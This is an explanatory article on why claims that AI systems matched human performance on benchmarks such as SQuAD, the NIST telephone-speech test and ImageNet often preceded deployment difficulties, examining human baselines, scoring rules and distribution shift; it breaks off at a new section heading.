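# Why claims that AI matched human performance have preceded deployment difficulties

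## What a claim of human-level performance says

A claim that an AI system has reached human-level performance means that it scored at least as well as people on some test. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and companies have made such claims about transcribing speech, recognising images, translating, reading and diagnosing disease, and related claims about driving. Putting the systems to use often proved harder than many readers expected, since they had taken the announcements to mean that machines could now do the work. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) write in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that in language research, a superhuman score often gives way to "abrupt disappointment" once someone applies the system to realistic data.

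In a typical case from January 2018, the Chinese company Alibaba announced that its software had beaten people on a Stanford University reading test, by 82.44 to 82.304. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) quoted Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, who expected the technology to spread to customer service, museum tutorials and patients' medical questions, "decreasing the need for human input in an unprecedented way." In the South China Morning Post, Li's *Artificial intelligence bot beats humans at reading in a first for machines* ran under a line about bots replacing customer service staff. Two weeks later, *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, answered no and called the result an academic milestone rather than a practical one. Nobody disputed the scores, only what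 followed from them, which depends on how such a test works.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Alibaba's software took the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). They selected 536 Wikipedia articles and paid online workers to write questions about individual paragraphs. Every answer had to be a stretch of text in the paragraph, so a system selects words from it rather than composing its own. The workers produced 107,785 question-answer pairs.

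The researchers then divided the articles at random. Four fifths became training data, the examples from which a system learns. A tenth became a development set, on which builders can check their progress, and the last tenth became the test set. Test items have to stay out of training, because a system that has already seen the answers can score well from memory. Stanford therefore keeps them secret. Teams submit their program code, as Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, explain, and Stanford runs it on the hidden questions and posts the score on a public ranking called a leaderboard. (The "more than 100,000 questions" in the press reports are the whole dataset, most of it training material.)

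SQuAD has two scoring rules. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with a recorded answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. The F1 score gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's words that occur in the recorded answer, and recall is the share of the recorded answer's words that the system supplied. Suppose the recorded answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". The exact-match score is 0. Precision is 1 and recall is 2/4, because the scoring ignores "the", so the F1 score is 0.67.

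The human baseline is the score that particular people obtained on a benchmark under particular conditions. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three workers' answers to each test question, then graded the second answer against the others as the human attempt. The answers after the first came from workers paid $9 an hour, with a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. The human score fell whenever two workers disagreed about where an answer should end. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist quoted by Full Fact, said the researchers had run the human evaluation to check the quality of the dataset, "not the humans' abilities."

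The headline claim depended heavily on the scoring rule. On Stanford's leaderboard, people score 82.304 on exact match and 91.221 on F1. Alibaba's system scored 82.440 and 88.607, and a Microsoft system from the same month scored 82.650 and 88.493. Both beat people on exact match but trailed them by more than two and a half points on F1. Alibaba's 0.136-point lead on exact match amounts to about a dozen questions in a test set of roughly ten thousand. Other systems passed the human F1 score that autumn, so the claim was only slightly premature.

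The SQuAD paper explained where its human score came from, but many benchmark reports do not. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and more than a quarter gave a score without saying how many people it came from. The team then tested people on 960 such questions under different viewing conditions. When participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds, 13 of 20 AI models outscored them. When participants read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, only 6 of the same models outscored them on the same questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took a test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under.

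### Parity and its neighbours

A system reaches human parity when its score equals or exceeds the human baseline on a benchmark. The score at which researchers declare parity is the benchmark threshold, which was 82.304 for exact match on SQuAD. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, writes that parity holds "in the tested corpus", meaning on that collection of examples, a qualifier that announcements tend to omit.

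Translation has no single answer key, because a sentence can be translated well in many ways. So in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) had bilingual judges rate human and machine translations from 0 to 100. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of ratings. They point out that parity in this sense means the machine translations are indistinguishable in quality from the human ones, not that they are better, and that both can still contain errors. A small study also meets this definition more easily than a large one, since a real difference can go undetected when there are few ratings.

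Announcements often use stronger words than "parity". "Superhuman" ought to mean better than the best people, as when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Declerck and colleagues observe that language researchers have applied "superhuman" to any system above the human baseline, whoever set that baseline. "Expert-level" means that the people in the comparison were qualified, but does not specify whether the system matched the average expert or the best one. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) compared a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays with four radiologists, and its abstract describes the system's level as "exceeding practicing radiologists". The system's F1 score of 0.435 was above the radiologists' average of 0.387, but below the 0.442 that one of them scored.

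Calling a benchmark "solved" is a claim about performance on its task. By 2023, the human baseline ranked only thirtieth on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard. This suggests that there was little left to learn from the benchmark, but it doesn't establish whether machines could read.

None of these words refers to usefulness. The deployment threshold is the performance at which using a system in a given setting is better than not using it. It depends on how much harm errors do and on what would happen without the system, and it can be higher or lower than the benchmark threshold. Beaver gives an example of each from speech recognition: a system that gets 1% of words wrong fails its users if the task depends on those words, while one that gets 15% wrong may serve them perfectly well if the errors are "uh" for "a". Alibaba's history shows that a system can be useful before parity. According to *Alibaba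 AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on the company's news site Alizila, the technology underlying the 2018 model had already been answering customers' questions during Alibaba's annual shopping festival for several years.

A system that matches human performance without being useful has a deployment difficulty, meaning that after the parity claim its operator withdraws it, restricts it, delays it for a long time, or can use it only with unplanned human checking. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, treats benchmark scores as proxies for what a system does for its users. "Nobody cares how well the system labels data on an already-labeled test set," he says in Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020).

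### From parity to readiness

To get from "the system matched people on the test" to "the system is ready for use", a reader has to assume five things.

1. The human score is a fair measure of what people can do.
2. The test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use.
3. The test measures the ability in its name.
4. Equalling the human average is good enough.
5. Doing the tested task amounts to doing the job.

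Each assumption can fail while the other four hold. For example, a postal company might have a machine that reads the address on an envelope and drops the envelope into the tray for the right delivery round. On a test set of photographed envelopes, the machine and the company's human sorters both get 97% right.

Perhaps the sorters who took the test were trainees who saw each photograph for two seconds, while experienced sorters holding the envelope get 99%. Then the human score was too low to be a fair comparison, and the machine is worse than the people it would replace, even though the rest of the test was sound.

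Even if the sorters' score is fair, the test photographs may not resemble the mail the machine will later sort. Suppose the company took them in June, when most of the mail has printed addresses. When handwritten cards arrive in December, the sorters stay at 97% but the machine drops to 85%.

The test might also have the wrong name. Suppose the company calls it a test of address reading but scores only the postcode. The machine reads postcodes as well as any sorter on envelopes exactly like those in the daily mail. But it cannot read street names, so it has to guess wherever two rounds share a postcode.

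Even if the machine sorts as well as the average sorter all year, it sends three letters in a hundred to the wrong tray. This hardly matters for advertising circulars. But the company also carries bank cards, under a contract that allows one error in a thousand, and it has met that limit by having a second sorter check every tray. For this mail, the benchmark threshold is 97% and the deployment threshold is 99.9%, so a machine at human parity, working alone, makes thirty times as many errors as the contract allows.

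Finally, mail sorters have other duties besides sorting. They forward letters for people who have moved, pull out leaking parcels, and work out that "the blue house by the church" means number 14. A company that replaces its sorters with a machine that has a perfect sorting record will learn about these other duties when customers complain that nobody is doing them.

The inference needs all five assumptions to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real doubts are seldom independent. If any assumption is false, the parity score no longer supports the inference, but the system may still be useful. The machine that fails on bank cards, for example, can still sort the circulars.

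### Who drew the inference

Researchers who reported parity often claimed less than the headlines did. Hassan and colleagues wrote that they did not claim their result would hold for other languages or kinds of text. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports an error rate of 4.94% on a large image-recognition benchmark, just below the 5.1% error rate of one trained human annotator on 1,500 images. It adds that the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

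*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported human parity on recorded telephone calls. Beaver writes that a reader might well conclude from this that such a system could transcribe speech in general as well as a person can.

Readers often inferred broader abilities from these test results themselves, but company spokespeople had sometimes already drawn most of that inference for them. Microsoft's announcement of the speech result opened by saying that its software recognised conversational speech as accurately as people do, and one of its executives predicted "a truly intelligent assistant". The cautions about background noise, accents and several people talking came much further down. A year later, Microsoft still listed noisy rooms, distant microphones and accented speech among the unsolved problems. Luo Si's remarks about customer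 service and medical questions went well beyond what a test of picking phrases out of Wikipedia could support.

Such claims now extend to AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or files. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a 75.0% success rate at operating a desktop computer from screenshots, against 72.4% for people. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.4 Breakthrough* covered the result on 5 March 2026. Driving has no equivalent of a hidden test set, so developers compare the crash rates of self-driving cars with those of human drivers. The table lists the main claims by date.

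| Field | Year of claim | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2015 | ImageNet 2012 |
| Speech | 2016 | NIST 2000 test set (Switchboard and CallHome) |
| Medical images | 2017 | ChestX-ray14 |
| Reading | 2018 | SQuAD 1.1 |
| Translation | 2018 | WMT 2017, Chinese to English news |
| Agents | 2026 | OSWorld-Verified |
| Driving | No single date | No shared benchmark |

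## The human baseline in speech recognition

The first of the five assumptions is that the human score fairly measures what people can do. This is usually hard to check because researchers seldom measure people twice on the same benchmark, but speech recognition is an exception. Within a few months in 2016 and 2017, Microsoft and IBM each had professionals transcribe the same recorded telephone calls, and they got different human scores. Microsoft's system had reached human parity according to Microsoft's figures, but no system had according to IBM's, and on half of the test none was close.

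### Word error rate

Both companies scored people and machines by word error rate. A scoring program lines up a transcript with a reference transcript, which serves as the answer key. It counts the words that the transcriber got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

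Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, quotes a caller who said "I don't know if I'm really afraid of spending too much". A transcriber who typed "I don't know if I'm afraid of the spending to much" would have omitted "really", added "the", and replaced "too" with "to". That is three errors in 11 words, an error rate of 27%.

The rate also depends on scoring rules unrelated to hearing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the official scoring for these telephone calls, which splits contractions, so that "don't" becomes "do not" and "I'm" becomes "I am". The caller's sentence then has 13 words, and the same three errors come to 23%. Every word counts equally, so dropping "really" counts the same as dropping "not", although only dropping "not" reverses the meaning.

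### Two sets of transcribers

The NIST test has two parts with 40 speakers each. In Switchboard (about 21,400 words), strangers discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome (about 21,600 words), friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

Before 2016, researchers commonly put the human error rate on Switchboard at about 4%. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) used that figure as its human baseline when IBM's system had an error rate of 8.0%. The 4% comes from Lippmann's review, which compared it with 43% for a good machine of the time. Lippmann explains that linguists and speech scientists had checked more than 14,000 transcribed words by repeated listening and group votes. But the reference for the result is "A. Martin, 1996. Personal communication", so other researchers had no data to examine. If 4% had remained the human baseline, no system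 of 2016 or 2017 would have come within a percentage point of it.

Xiong and colleagues measured the human error rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a large commercial transcription vendor every week. One of the vendor's workers transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened to it and corrected the transcript. One week the researchers added the test calls to the work-list "without further comment", so the transcribers did not know they were being compared with a machine. They worked from the same isolated segments as the system, typically a short sentence or a fragment from one side of a call. Their error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the system.

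The Microsoft system made about 21 fewer word errors than the vendor on Switchboard and about 65 fewer on CallHome. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reports that standard significance tests found no significant difference between the two sets of transcripts. Both researchers had worked on the Microsoft system. The data therefore support the claim that the system matched the vendor, but not the original abstract's stronger claim that it "edges past the human benchmark".

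At IBM, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) thought 5.9% looked too high for a human word error rate. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, they had the transcription company Appen repeat the measurement more carefully. Appen chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each worked independently, listened to the audio three or four times, and spent 12 to 14 minutes on every minute of speech. A senior transcriber then checked the work of all three. The table gives everyone's word error rates.

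| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues used transcriber 2 as the human baseline. They concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but that nobody had achieved it yet, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream".

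IBM picked its best transcriber after seeing the scores, which slightly favours people in the comparison. This choice decided the result on Switchboard, where IBM's system, with an error rate of 5.5%, beat both transcriber 1's checked transcript and the 5.7% average of the three unchecked transcripts. IBM could have claimed parity by using a different row of its own table. On CallHome, no choice of transcriber would have produced parity, since even the worst unchecked transcript was 1.6 points better than IBM's system. The only human score on CallHome that a machine of the time could match was the one Microsoft reported.

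### Why the CallHome scores differ

Most of the gap between 11.3% and 6.8% seems to come from omissions. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people may skip what they are unsure of, or that professionals who have to work fast leave out small words.

Stolcke and Droppo point to another likely cause. IBM's transcribers had access to the entire conversation, so they could get used to each speaker and work out unfamiliar words from context. Microsoft's transcribers got disconnected excerpts from conversations between people who shared much knowledge and had no reason to explain it. This would matter less on Switchboard, where strangers have to make themselves understood, and where the two companies' human scores differ by less than a point.

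Microsoft used isolated segments because its system handled each utterance without any memory of the previous one, so people and machine worked under the same conditions. Stolcke and Droppo concede that this deprived people of a potential advantage over the technology. Identical conditions are fair for comparing how well each can transcribe a fragment, but for judging whether the system can take over the work, they make people look worse than they would be with the whole call in front of them. On CallHome, then, the first assumption was false, because the human score was well below what professionals could do.

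### Speakers the system had heard before

IBM also objected to the machine's score, because 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. A system can learn how a particular person talks, and Saon and colleagues describe their models as very good at memorising speech patterns from training. These speakers were unfamiliar to the vendor's transcribers, as most speakers would be to a system in use.

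Stolcke and Droppo tested whether the overlap mattered by separating out the four speakers who were new to the system. The machine's error rate was 7.5% on those four and 5.9% on the rest. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four new speakers were apparently harder to understand. But a comparison that relies on four people can't rule out a familiarity effect of half a percentage point, which is several times Microsoft's lead.

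A parity claim clearly had its best chance on the Switchboard test. IBM also ran its 2017 system on four other sets of telephone calls that researchers had not used for more than a decade, and its error rates there ranged from 7.1% to 8.3%. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) gives human error rates of 6.0%, 4.5% and 4.7% for three of these sets. The 2017 system's rates on the same three were 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.7%, so people were ahead by 2.3 to 3.5 points on recordings of the same general kind. Speaker overlap may explain only part of the difference from Switchboard.

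### The later record

*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. The Microsoft team left CallHome for future work. Four years later, Tüske and colleagues reached 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, achieving what IBM had called a "distant dream". They were cautious about the Switchboard result because most of the speakers were in the training data, the team had tuned the system's settings on the test set, and the human error rate "might also have been overestimated".

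By then the reference transcripts had also become a problem. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a professional linguist to correct them. Most of the corrections undid the automatic splitting of contractions, and others fixed real mistakes. The corrected references alone lowered the error rates of six speech recognisers by 1.7 to 2.4 points. After further changes to the scoring, IBM's 2021 system had an error rate of 2.3%. Roughly half of its apparent errors had come from the references and the scoring rules. Faulty references penalise people as well as machines, so they don't necessarily favour either, but a lead of 0.1 points is too small to be meaningful on a test with faults of this size.

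Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts of the same calls from human transcription services. Two services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, and charged $2.75 and $1.25 per minute of audio respectively. Two others, at $2.00 and $0.79, had error rates of 11.7% and 13.0%, mainly because their transcribers left words out. The best commercial speech recogniser had an error rate of 4.5% and cost about three cents a minute. If anything, the comparison favours people, since the linguist could consult the four human transcripts while correcting the references, but not the machine transcripts. By 2022, at least on this test, it was much harder to object that the machines had been compared with a weak human baseline.

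A system can match the human error rate but make different errors. Stolcke and Droppo found that people and the system mostly got the same short words wrong. They showed visitors at a speech conference pairs of faulty transcripts, one human and one automatic, next to the correct text. The visitors identified the human one in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The main difference Stolcke and Droppo noticed was that the system often wrote "uh-huh" for "uh". In conversation these are nearly opposites, since "uh-huh" invites the other person to go on and "uh" signals that the speaker hasn't finished.

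Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, examined the same Microsoft transcripts in more detail. They could not reproduce the published error rates because Microsoft had not documented how it cleaned up the text. By their own scoring, the machine's error rate was 6.9% on Switchboard and 12.9% on CallHome, compared with 7.0% and 14.0% for the vendor's transcribers, so the machine still matched them. But the transcribers tended to miss words, while the machine tended to write wrong ones. On CallHome, people left out more than 13% of conversational words such as "uh-huh" and "well". The machine was 80% more likely than people to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or verb. Word error rate counts a missing "uh-huh" and a wrong noun equally, although the wrong noun is worse for most uses of a transcript.

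### Which human is the right standard

Microsoft's researchers measured transcribers doing their normal work because, as Stolcke and Droppo explain, they wanted a benchmark that corresponded to ordinary high-volume professional transcription. The researchers never said that they had found the limit of human ability. Stolcke and Droppo add that IBM's procedure did not find the limit either. IBM could have hired more transcribers or let them confer about difficult passages, which "raises the question of where to draw the line on human effort".

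The human baseline varies greatly with how the transcription is done. On a related set of calls, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which publishes speech collections for research, found that careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. Lippmann describes a study in which individual listeners had an error rate of 1.9% on sentences from business news, while majority votes among three listeners reduced it to 0.5%. Microsoft's system also combined several recognisers. Their separate error rates on Switchboard ran from 6.4% to 7.7%, and only the combination reached 5.8%. The parity result therefore compared the combined output of several recognisers with the work of one transcriber and one checker.

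IBM objected that machines had not yet matched people, because expert transcribers who are asked for high-quality work make fewer errors than Microsoft had reported. IBM was right about experts, and Microsoft's claim was also correct for the vendor it used on Switchboard. The companies disagreed less about the facts than about which people "human parity" should refer to.

The best way to judge whether a system is ready for use is to compare it with whoever would otherwise do the job, working as they normally would. That means the vendor's average worker for a company that would otherwise buy routine transcripts, and a careful expert for a court that needs an exact record. A panel of experts is a better guide to the scientific question of how much of a recording anyone could make out, but few customers would pay for one. Microsoft's Switchboard baseline was therefore quite reasonable for Microsoft,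 which was buying transcripts every week from the vendor that produced the baseline, but it was a poor basis for claims about people in general.

A speech recognition system well short of human accuracy can still be worth using, because sometimes the realistic alternative is no transcript at all. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a word error rate of 5.14% for its automatic transcripts against human references, while two people transcribing the same clips differed on only 2.57% of words. The paper calls the gap modest, although the automatic error rate is twice the rate of human disagreement. Modest is probably a fair description for a collection too large to transcribe by hand. Conversational speech also remains much harder to transcribe than read speech. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports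 that the best current system has an error rate of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, depending on the dataset.

### Current recommendations

Researchers who design AI evaluations still disagree about the right human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. That baseline suits a claim about general abilities. For transcribing telephone calls, however, the sample would consist mostly of people who had never transcribed anything, and a machine would probably have reached parity with them earlier.

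*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning research experiments, goes to the other extreme. Its developers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted every task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This guards against a baseline that is too easy to beat, but the best of five attempts will tend to be better than the best of two, so the baseline depends partly on how many experts the developers can afford.

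Reporting standards let developers make this choice but ask them to explain it. Besides the participant details mentioned earlier, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for any differences between the human and AI tests and for the resources people could use. Developers must justify summarising the human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. Under these rules, IBM would have had to justify using the best transcriber, and Microsoft would have had to report how many transcribers it tested, which its paper doesn't mention. Developers with no human baseline must explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

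The two speech papers were much more open about their human baselines than most benchmark reports. IBM printed every transcriber's score, so a reader who disagrees with its choice of baseline can substitute another. Microsoft shared its transcripts, and nearly five years after the parity paper, Mansfield and colleagues used them to discover that the human transcribers and the machine had made different kinds of mistakes. In contrast, when Kang and colleagues audited image-question benchmarks, only one of the 49 reports they found with a human baseline stated a time limit for the people who took the test, even though viewing time changed how many models beat people in the team's own experiment.

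## Test data and real conditions

Even a fair human baseline doesn't establish the second assumption, that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training or test inputs and those it receives in use. In the mail-sorting example, December's handwritten cards were a distribution shift. The machine no longer matched the human sorters because only its accuracy fell. If the sorters had found the cards equally hard, the machine would still have matched them. A re-test on new inputs is therefore most informative when people take it too.

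A score can also fall on new inputs because of overfitting to a reused test set. Teams try many versions of a system on the same test items and keep the best one. Some versions do well partly through luck on those items, so the winning score slightly overstates how well the system would do even on new items of exactly the same kind.

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the label only in the dataset. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands in a meadow, a system can learn to recognise cows by the grass and will miss a cow on a beach. A new test set from the same source wouldn't reveal this, because nearly all its cows would be in meadows too. The errors appear only when the background changes, which is one reason distribution shift harms performance so much.

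### The ImageNet claim

Image recognition is useful for separating these causes because researchers rebuilt its best-known test from scratch. That test, the ImageNet benchmark, has 1,000 categories, including goblets and more than a hundred breeds of dog. In its annual competition, a system got five guesses per photograph and made an error only if none of them matched the label. In 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft, reported a system with an error rate of 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for humans.

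The human error rate of 5.1% comes from the competition organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It belongs to one of the two people tested, who practised on 500 images and labelled 1,500. The other practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%, with nearly half the errors coming from a failure to notice that the right category was on the list. If the organisers had tested only the less practised person, machines would have passed people in 2013, when the best entry had an error rate of 11.2%. On the 204 images that both people labelled, both were wrong about 2.4%, while the best system of 2014 got 4.9% wrong.

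The 5.1% is based on 1,500 images, so it has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, roughly seven times the lead that He's team reported.

The organisers also compared the kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the better annotator's errors were fine distinctions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and another quarter came from forgetting that a category existed. The 2014 system had more trouble with very small or thin objects and with colour-filtered photographs, which accounted for 13 of its errors and only one of the annotator's. Such filters are a mild distribution shift that people hardly notice.

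### Rebuilding the test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images from Flickr, as before, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each category. Existing systems' accuracy on the first guess was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. The best system, from 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses, its error rate rose from about 4% to about 10%, roughly twice the human annotator's rate on the old photographs.

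To find the cause, the researchers split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

A system's error rate can differ between the original test images and new ones for three reasons. The first is overfitting to the old test set, measured as the difference between the system's error rate on the original images and the rate it would have on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. The second is distribution shift, measured as the difference between the error rates it would have on unlimited supplies of the old and new kinds of images. The third is luck in the draw of new images, measured as the difference between the error rate it would have on an unlimited supply of the new kind and its rate on the images actually drawn. With 10,000 images, luck could explain a change of about one point, but not eleven.

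Overfitting is harder to rule out, because researchers had been tuning systems on these images for almost ten years. But if tuning had caused the drop, later systems should have lost more than early ones, and they lost slightly less. AlexNet, the network that started the field's rapid progress in 2012, lost 12.5 points, while the best system of 2018 lost 10.7. Across all the systems, the relation was close to a straight line:

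new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each one-point gain in accuracy on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have reduced every system's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount, but they consider distribution shift a more likely explanation.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also shows that a small change in how test photographs are chosen can have a large effect on accuracy. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs and selected those that belonged to a category. The share of workers who select a photograph is a rough measure of how obvious it is. When the researchers matched this share to the original test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on average than on the original. When they instead took the ten most-selected photographs in each category,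 accuracy was 2.1 points higher. They had checked both new sets by hand and removed wrong labels. The choice between these two methods, which few readers of a headline would hear about, moved the average score by about 14 points. This is roughly the gap between the worst and best neural networks in the study, leaving out AlexNet and a few small networks designed to match it.

The new photographs might have been harder for people too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five of the researchers labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new photographs, shuffled together. These labellers trained for two months, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories, and consulted a dog-show judge on the hardest breeds. About a fifth of the images had more than one valid label, so the researchers counted any valid label as correct. The table gives the accuracy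 of three systems and the five people.

| | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used older network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, the best system | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Between the original photographs and the new ones, no human labeller's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point, while every system's fell by at least five. The best system beat two of the five labellers on the original photographs but trailed all five on the new ones. The labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the systems of early 2015, when He's team reported passing human performance.

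The labellers were unusually dedicated, and A, B and C had reviewed the test images at least six months earlier, though D and E had not and still beat the best system. So the experiment doesn't establish that an ordinary person would have beaten the machines of 2015. Most people would do badly at telling 118 breeds of dog apart. But on the 590 categories of objects, where expertise matters less, the best labeller scored above 99% on both sets, while the best system scored 95% on the old photographs and 89% on the new. For a machine that will have to recognise things in future photographs, the labellers' similar accuracy on both sets matters more than their average scores.

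Faulty labels explain some of the original drop. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the public set on which most researchers test. They found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new photographs have wrong labels. This estimate may be too high because it assumes that today's models would be equally accurate on both sets if the labels were right, which is the point in dispute. It still fits the earlier results quite well, since the drop was 11 to 14 points by the original labels but 5 to 8 when Shankar's team reviewed every answer.

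### Unusual angles and newer models

ObjectNet was a much harsher test. To build it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions about which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 pictures include chairs lying on their sides and hammers on beds. The usual cues from the background no longer helped, and systems that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower. Wrong labels can't account for that drop. Volkov and colleagues report at least 436 among the 18,574 images whose categories overlap with ImageNet's, or about 2%.

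Newer models have closed much of this gap, mainly by learning from more varied data. In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the web instead of ImageNet's labels. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On the photographs Recht's team had collected, CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 scored 64.3%. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. A buyer who compared only their ImageNet scores would have missed this 40-point difference in recognising objects in odd positions.

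Some weaknesses persist in 2026. Volkov and colleagues report that every model they tested did worse on toys, drawings and other imitations of an object. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost only about 2 points, while EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled images, lost almost 10. When the team cropped photographs tightly around single objects, models of this older type lost up to 33 points, compared with 16 for Google's Gemma 4. Some of that loss comes from the small size of the crops, but the results also suggest that the older models rely heavily on an object's surroundings. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that combine images and text, likewise concludes that such models need to be more robust to natural variation.

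### Speech outside the benchmarks

Speech recognition has a similar problem with more ordinary inputs. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), working-age adults with fairly standard accents dominate the usual training and test recordings. Customers of voice products also include young children, people in their eighties, people who learned the language late, and people calling from a bus.

Four years after Microsoft claimed parity on telephone calls, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, tested three commercial systems on a public benchmark of calls and on their own collection of real conversations, and found error rates well above the best published results. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) at Google, in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, also complained that systems with impressive benchmark results "struggle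 to generalize across use cases". Maheshwari, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *ASR Benchmarking*, partly blamed popular benchmarks that lack the pauses, interruptions and varied accents of real conversation.

*Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a Dutch experiment with a single speech recognition system. The system's word error rate was 5.5% on broadcast news and 20.8% on telephone conversations. On recordings of people of different ages, including non-native speakers, the rate was 36.2% when they read aloud and 47.5% when they talked to a machine, as users of a voice assistant do.

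### Averages and groups

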